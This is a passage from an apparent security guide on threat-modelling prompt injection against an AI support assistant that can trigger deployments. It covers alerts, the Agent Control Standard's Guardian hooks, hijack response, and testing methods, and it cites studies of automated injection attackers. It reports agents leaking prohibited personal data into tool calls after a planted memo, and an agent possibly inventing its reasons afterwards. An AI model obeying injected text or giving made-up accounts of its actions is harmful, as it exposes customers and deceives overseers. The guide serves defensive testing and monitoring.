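Alerts on first use can detect a wider range of activity. One rule in Elastic's *Update v8.19.20* raises an alert the first time someone successfully uses a long-term Amazon cloud key from a particular internet address. The rule doesn't cover temporary keys, so a company that has switched to them would need another one. The software company could similarly watch for the assistant's first deployment of a branch, or the pipeline's first connection to a new address. These alerts can also catch the kind of change seen at Cline, where the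 unauthorised release came from a user account instead of the usual workflow.

First-use alerts don't suit every tool. The assistant emails a new recipient whenever there is a new customer, so an alert on new recipients would go off all day. A first-use alert also fires only once for each new pattern, so if an analyst dismisses it by mistake, the attacker's later calls look normal.

### The agent's own explanation

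After an alert, someone will probably ask the agent why it acted. The answer may suggest where to look, but it is weak evidence because the model may make up a reason afterwards, as the PocketOS agent may have done, or repeat one the attacker supplied.

A harmful tool call can also be valid and leave no sign in the agent's final response. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five model configurations a fictional customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation and asked them to prepare a product offer. A planted memo claimed that the offer required those details. In 40 of the 90 sessions with a policy restricting their use, the models put prohibited details into the arguments of a tool call. The researchers only captured the proposed calls, so no data was sent, but a company that logged only the agents' responses could have missed all 40. It needs to record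 the raw arguments and check them before the call runs.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of messages, tool calls, the model's written reasoning and system events. A signature can show that a record hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the written reasoning caused an action, so investigators should give more weight to the tool calls.

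### The Agent Control Standard

Agent platforms differ in what they record and where a company can intervene. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to give them a common interface for recording and intervention. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) reports that version 0.1.0 became public on 27 May 2026. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor to the standard. In September OWASP announced that its generative-AI project had received the standard as a donation. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials.

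ACS covers three things:

- Enforcement points, which it calls hooks. At set moments, such as before a tool call, the agent's software pauses and sends the details to a separate program, the Guardian Agent. The Guardian can allow, deny or modify the action, ask about it, or defer it.
- Tracing. The agent's software records each step in OpenTelemetry, a common format for tracing what programs do, or in OCSF, a common format for security events.
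- A component inventory. The agent's software sends the Guardian a list of its models, tools, MCP servers, knowledge sources and memory stores.

OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF*, which seems to describe an earlier version of the standard, treats an agent's tool use as a type of "API Activity", an existing OCSF category, so security staff can search for it with the tools they already use for other programs.

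The proposed documentation for version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard defines 16 hooks, but only a small core is mandatory. The core includes the five verdicts and a session record with a running hash, a kind of fingerprint that makes later changes easier to detect. The optional parts include tracing, the inventory, records of where each value came from, and hashes that cover the content of requests as well as their metadata. A supplier could therefore implement the core and still leave the company unable to tell that a stranger's ticket supplied the version number. A buyer should ask which optional parts the product includes.

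The inventory has a similar gap. The agent's software sends the basic version once per session. Only a further extension reports changes during the session, such as a newly connected MCP server.

Much of the software may not exist yet. The roadmap in a copy of the Agent Control Standard's introductory page limits version 0.1 to documentation, definitions and requirements. Working agent instrumentation and a sample Guardian are planned for version 1, tools for converting the inventory to standard formats for version 2, and support for denying and modifying actions within MCP for version 3. But Zenity's launch announcement describes reference implementations and tooling as already open source. A company should check the current code before relying on either account.

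ACS also relies on the Guardian to make the right decision, and the Guardian can reliably stop the deployment path only if it applies a fixed rule, such as a comparison with the approvals list. The hooks cover only the agent's own activity, so the company itself still has to carry the identifier into the pipeline and the cloud logs.

### Which alerts should block

If an action is hard to undo or as fast as the deletion at PocketOS, a notification comes too late, so the check has to block the call before it runs. But every false alarm then interrupts legitimate work. At the larger company, blocking on every alarm would stop about 100 legitimate sessions a day, or about one every five days with the narrower filter.

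For the example assistant, a reasonable division is:

| Alert | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a version without a current approval | Block | A fixed rule decides, and an honest request can wait for a developer |
| Lookup of a customer other than the one who filed the ticket | Block | The company can't take back a disclosure |
| Use of a decoy credential | Block, and suspend the account that used it | No legitimate task needs it |
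| First deployment of a branch | Hold until a developer approves | It may be legitimate, but it changes production |
| First connection from the pipeline to a new address | Notify, or block if the pipeline has a fixed list of destinations | Software updates can cause new connections |
| Suspicious phrases in a ticket | Notify | Customers may quote error messages or ask about security |
| Agent's explanation doesn't match its calls | Notify | The explanation is unreliable either way |

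An alert on suspicious text is still useful as one condition in a sequence rule. If a session reads a ticket with suspicious phrases and then requests a deployment, the company can hold the request, even though neither event alone would justify a hold.

Attackers can also exploit automatic blocking. If one suspicious ticket shut down the assistant for everybody, a stranger could stop the whole support department by filing such tickets repeatedly. The block should therefore apply only to the call or the session, unless there is evidence that the attacker has reached a shared account.

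A blocked call should still trigger an alert. When the pipeline refuses to deploy an unapproved version, the request may have come from an attacker who is about to try another route.

### Responding to a hijack

Once someone has confirmed a hijack, or has good reason to suspect one, the response should follow this order:

1. Stop the agent.
2. Revoke every credential it could reach.
3. Preserve its context and logs.
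4. Clear poisoned memory and caches.
5. Reverse its changes.
6. Search for the same text elsewhere.

Stopping the agent means ending its session, blocking new ones and cancelling any pipeline run it started. The team should keep the machine, which may hold evidence that no log contains. The team should also practise these steps. Zuplo cites a survey by the vendor Kiteworks in which 60% of organisations couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent.

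The list of credentials to revoke comes from the inventory of indirect reach, because the logs may not show what an attacker copied. For the example assistant, the list includes the assistant's own accounts and tokens, the pipeline's service account and everything in the secret store. Elastic Security Labs' *CI/CD pipeline abuse* notes that a typical deployment workflow holds cloud credentials, publishing tokens and a code-repository token. In the 2026 attack on Aqua Security's Trivy project, stolen tokens still worked weeks after the theft. After revoking the credentials, the team should try each one to confirm that the system refuses it, a check that would have exposed Cline's mistake with its npm token.

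The team has to preserve evidence before clearing anything. It should copy the recorded context, tool calls, pipeline and cloud logs, original ticket, and current contents of memory and caches to storage that none of the affected accounts can write to.

An agent with memory may follow the same injected text again as soon as it restarts. Agent Memory Guard, an open-source OWASP tool, keeps snapshots that an operator can use to restore an earlier state, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026). The operator has to choose a snapshot taken before the memory was poisoned, and the linked logs are the best way to find out when that happened. The tool's detectors can help, but they can't prove that a snapshot is clean. They caught 37 of 40 attacks in the project's own benchmark, and the project hasn't yet tested them against attackers who adapt to its published rules. The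 example assistant has no memory, so its team would check the wiki and the pipeline's cache instead.

Reversing the changes comes fifth because an attacker who still has a working credential can make them again. But delay adds to the damage, so the team shouldn't wait for a full investigation. Once the assistant is off and the pipeline has a new credential, one developer can reinstall the right version while a colleague copies the logs. If the attacker read customers' details, the company also has to identify those customers and tell them.

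The final search should cover tickets, wiki pages, chat messages and production logs. The attacker may have filed several versions of the ticket, so besides the exact words, the team should look for other mentions of version 3.1, other tickets from the same account, and every session that read the same passage. Even a session that didn't request a deployment may have recommended the old version to a worker who hasn't followed the recommendation yet.

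## Testing the path and judging whether the threat model is finished

The company now has a redesigned pipeline, a set of alerts and a plan for responding to a hijack, but nobody has checked that they work. Three kinds of test can do this, and their results differ in how much they prove:

| Test | What the tester does | If the harmful action happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step test | Checks one condition, usually without the model | The condition holds, though another step may still stop the attack | The attacker can't use that step in that way |
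| Assumed-hijack test | Tells the agent directly to do something unauthorised | The controls behind the model don't work | A control stopped that tool call, and would do so whatever the ticket said |
| End-to-end test | Starts at the real entry point and adapts to the defences | The whole path works | This tester didn't find a way through |

### Testing one step

A step test checks one row of the path record, such as whether the assistant's token can deploy an unapproved version. The tester sends that deployment request to a copy of the pipeline and checks which version it installed. The test doesn't involve a language model, so a few runs are enough. For the original pipeline, this result would have resolved the largest uncertainty in the 43% estimate.

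The tester should use an account with exactly the assistant's permissions, because an administrator's account may succeed where the assistant's would fail. If the pipeline rejects the attempt, the tester should try to deploy an approved version with the same token a minute later. If that works, the rejection probably wasn't caused by an expired token or a mistyped service name.

### Assuming the hijack

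In an assumed-hijack test, the tester skips the injection and gives the agent the instruction a successful attacker would give it. For the example assistant, the tester could type "Deploy version 3.1 of the test service" in a copy of the system. Version 3.1 should be a harmless version that no developer has approved.

AgentDojo includes a check similar to the assumed-hijack test, but it measures what the agent can do rather than what the controls allow. Hofer and colleagues explain that the benchmark also gives the agent each injected task openly, as if the user had asked for it. Otherwise, an agent that couldn't make a bank transfer at all would appear to have resisted the attacker.

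If the model refuses the instruction, no request reaches the pipeline, so the pipeline goes untested. To test it anyway, the tester can tell the copy to obey the instruction, as Gong and Deng did with PlanGuard, or make the tool call directly under the assistant's identity.

One refused request isn't enough either. The tester has to get each part of the required approval wrong in turn:

| Request | Correct result |
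|---|---|
| A version that no developer has approved | Refuse |
| A version approved two years ago for another fault | Refuse |
| A version approved for a different service | Refuse |
| A version whose approval someone has already used | Refuse |
| A branch | Refuse |
| A version approved for the current fault | Deploy |

Without the last row, a broken pipeline that refused everything would pass.

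The test copy needs the same permissions and policies as production, but its own credentials, caches and data. If it shares a cache with the release job, the test could change production.

### Why a failed injection proves little

Suppose the tester instead files 100 malicious tickets and none leads to a deployment. The assistant may have resisted them all, but the ticket system may also have cut off the text before the assistant received it, or the tester may not be very good at writing injections. If he uses software to write them, it may also produce weak ones or none at all. When Hofer and colleagues had one language model write injections for another, stronger models wrote more effective ones, while models with safety training sometimes refused to write any.

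Even if the tickets were as good as an attacker's, 100 failures are compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who filed another 100 tickets would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, without any added defence. Two types of fixed injection failed on all 420 tasks. A program that kept rewriting its injections succeeded on 28 of 40 tasks, with up to 248 attempts at each. As Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, this comparison favours the rewriting program, because the researchers had chosen those 40 tasks after simple attacks broke them on a smaller model. But a second rewriting program, with up to 250 attempts per task, succeeded on only 16 of the same 40. A company that tested with only the second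 program would have recorded as safe at least 12 tasks that the first could break.

A blocked action in a test that assumes the model is hijacked is stronger evidence than a failed injection. The model is already doing what the attacker wants, so a better-worded prompt couldn't give the attacker more control over it. The result still covers only the calls the tester tried and the routes that go through the control. It doesn't cover, for example, a worker who reads the assistant's recommendation and asks a developer to approve version 3.1.

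### Testing from the real entry point

An end-to-end test covers what the other two leave out. The tester opens a trial account in the copy and files a ticket through the ordinary form, which a support worker handles as usual. The tester changes his approach after each failure. If the assistant resists an order to deploy 3.1, for example, he could describe a fault that 3.1 appears to fix and try to persuade the worker. He should know how the defences work, since a real attacker may find out.

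This is also the best way to test detection and response. The tester can see whether the identifier from the ticket reaches the cloud log, whether anyone notices the alert, and how long the team takes to stop the assistant. These results are useful even if no attack succeeds.

The test should also include tickets that contain no injection. He et al. warn that a model trained to resist injections may learn to abandon the user's task whenever something looks suspicious. In their tests with Qwen3-4B, a tester who counted only hijacks would have considered the PromptGuard classifier nearly perfect, because it let through only 0.24% of one type of attack. But the agent completed just 16% of its users' tasks during those attacks, compared with 32% without any defence.

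The report of a failed end-to-end test should include the number of attempts, the techniques used, the model version and what the tester knew about the system. Without these details, "we tried prompt injection and it didn't work" could come from someone who spent an afternoon copying phrases from the internet.

### Thousands of findings from a few tricks

A successful test can also mislead if it produces thousands of findings. He et al. studied two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn to write injections by being rewarded for each one that works. Developers can then use the successful injections to train a model to resist them.

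The researchers ran both attackers on the same 560 practice tasks and retrained the target model on each collection. They then attacked the retrained models on 40 different tasks, using three methods that neither collection had included. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, along with those for the researchers' own attacker, PIPETTE-Red. The last row is the result of whichever of the three methods did best:

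| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 33.39% | 68.75% | 70.54% |
| Working injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| New tasks hijacked after retraining | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

PISmith found far more working injections than RL-Hammer, but training on them produced a weaker defence in three of the four combinations of model and training method tested. In all but one combination, the two defences differed by only one or two tasks out of 40, so this is weak evidence that PISmith's collections are generally worse. It is better evidence that developers can't judge how much a collection will help by counting its successful injections.

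He et al. think both attackers kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. The attackers had incentives to vary their attacks, but these were based on differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its incentive by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model identify the strategies in each collection as it grew, and rate how well those strategies explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 out of 1, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE-Red, which earns an extra reward for using a new strategy, reached about 0.6. Its collection was also the largest, so size isn't a problem if the collection is varied. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't checked the ratings against human judgment, and that a lack of variety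 may not be the only cause.

*AutoPI* (2026) measures variety as the share of techniques on a fixed list that produced at least one success. It labels each injection by the techniques its text contains, because a program set to use one technique may generate something else.

The reviewer also needs to count distinct attack paths. Suppose 500 tickets get the original assistant to deploy an old version by claiming that it fixes a fault. These are one finding, and the check in the pipeline would stop all of them. If the same claim also works after an employee copies it into the wiki, that's a second path, because a control on tickets might not cover it. The report should give the number of paths and the techniques that worked on each. The number of successful texts is useful mainly for estimating a success rate.

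### The acceptance list

A reviewer can accept a threat model when it meets these conditions:

1. Every path names its attacker, its agent identity and its effect.
2. Every precondition has dated evidence.
3. Every high-ranked path has a cut that doesn't rely on the model, or a named person who owns the remaining risk.
4. Every path has a detection point.
5. Every path has a test result.

Here is the list applied to the redesigned assistant's deployment path and to a path that the redesign left open:

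| Condition | A ticket gets the assistant to deploy an unapproved version | A ticket persuades a developer to approve a bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, identity and effect | Trial customer; pipeline's service account; customers get an old version | The same |
| Evidence | Ticket form, function schema and pipeline policy | Approval procedure, but nothing on how developers judge requests |
| Cut or owner | The pipeline refuses the version | No cut; the head of engineering owns the risk |
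| Detection point | Alert on a refused request | Alert when an approved version is older than the current one |
| Test result | Five bad requests refused, one good request deployed | None |

The first path is ready, but the second still needs evidence and a test. Naming an owner means that someone with the authority to pay for a fix has agreed in writing to go without one, preferably until a set date, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

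Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for every high-priority step. That is sensible if the controls really are independent, but two checks against the same approvals list aren't, because both fail if someone can alter the list.

None of the five conditions can reveal a path that nobody has thought of. As a rough check, two reviewers can build paths separately from the same inventory. If one finds eight and the other six, with four in common, they have found ten between them. The method biologists use to estimate animal populations would put the total at 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12, so about two may be missing. That estimate is probably too low because both reviewers will tend to find the obvious paths. If the two lists have hardly anything in common, the threat model clearly isn't finished.

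### Common failures and their signs

Some mistakes are visible in the record itself:

| Failure | Sign in the record | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the tool's name | "Deployment tool", with no arguments or account | Get the schema and the effective permissions |
| Ignoring shared state | No caches, wiki pages or memory in any path | List what other programs read after the agent writes |
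| Counting a probabilistic filter as a cut | The cut has a percentage next to it | Recalculate the path as if the filter had failed |
| Assuming approval works | "A human approves", with no test result | Plant a harmless bad request and see who approves it |
| Leaving the model unrevised | The newest evidence is older than the current configuration | Compare the two and repeat the affected tests |

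The PocketOS token is an example of the first failure, and Cline's shared cache is an example of the second.

Schneider suggests automatically increasing scrutiny when people approve more than 95% of requests. That could catch an approver who has stopped reading, but it could also penalise one who receives mostly good requests. Planting a bad request tests directly whether an approver will reject it. Approvers should know that such tests take place, but not when.

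### When to revise the threat model

A threat model is only finished for the system the reviewer examined. A new tool, trigger, model or credential should reopen it, and so should a new source of text:

| Change | What it could alter | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, or a new function in an old one | The actions an attacker can reach | The inventory and the assumed-hijack tests |
| New trigger | Who can start the agent, and how often | The forward search from the entry point |
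| New model | How often a hijack succeeds, and what the agent can do afterwards | End-to-end tests, and assumed-hijack tests that use the model |
| New or broader credential | The blast radius | Step tests and the search for indirect reach |
| New source of text | Who can write to the context | The list of entry points and the forward search |

An updated model needs new tests even if its developer has trained it to resist injections. He et al. attacked the original model and then trained it once, and they note that this procedure can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the trained version. A more capable model may also carry out an attacker's instructions that the old one couldn't.

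Some changes come from suppliers, like GitHub's faster removal of old cache entries. Comparing each tool's schema and description with a stored copy reveals some of these changes, but Schneider points out that this misses a tool whose behavior changes while its description stays the same. The six deployment requests don't depend on the description, so the company can run them automatically before every release.

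### Linking steps to audit evidence

A company may also have to show its controls to an auditor, for example to be certified under AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents. According to Schneider, the standard has about fifty requirements, which an accredited auditor checks before issuing a one-year certificate, with new tests every quarter. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) is a table that links these requirements to OWASP's top ten risks for agents, in both directions.

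To use it, the reviewer tags a step with an OWASP risk, looks up the linked requirements, and finds the evidence that each one asks for. The crosswalk labels a link "Primary" if the requirement directly addresses the core of the risk and "Secondary" if it only supports other controls. Part of the deployment path might look like this:

| Step | OWASP risk | Some of the Primary requirements | Possible evidence |
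|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | Agent goal hijack | B001, adversarial testing | End-to-end test results |
| Call the tool | Tool misuse and exploitation | D003, restrict unsafe tool calls | Log of each call with its parameters |
| Change production | Identity and privilege abuse | B006, prevent unauthorised agent actions | Configuration of the services the agent may reach |

Schneider quotes the crosswalk's own caveat that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". For the last row, the reviewer could have obtained that configuration for the original assistant too. It would have correctly listed the pipeline as a service the assistant may reach, but a stranger's ticket could still have put an old version on the live servers. The result of the six deployment requests proves that the path is closed, so the reviewer should attach it to the same row.

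A requirement may also fit a step less well than its title suggests. Schneider gives the example of E006, which the crosswalk links to supply-chain risks. E006 covers checks on model suppliers, so a company that relies on it for the author of an MCP server has to explain why it applies.

The crosswalk lists eight areas where AIUC-1 had no requirement, or only a partial one, for a control to link to. Schneider found that several had improved by the standard's July 2026 release, but some of the new items, such as detecting changes to a tool's definition, are "supplemental", so an auditor checks them only if the company includes them. The standard still did not require a kill switch that stops a compromised agent. If a control like these is needed to block an attack path, the company should keep it and record the path as the reason. Otherwise, someone may later remove it because no auditor asked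 for it.

AIUC-1 changes every quarter, and the crosswalk cites one requirement that has since been retired, so the reviewer should check each requirement number against the current version. A certificate also doesn't show how varied the tests were. LRQA, an assurance firm that partners with AIUC-1, advertises thousands of adversarial simulations every quarter. A customer should ask how many techniques and paths those simulations covered, and whether any assumed that the hijack had already succeeded.
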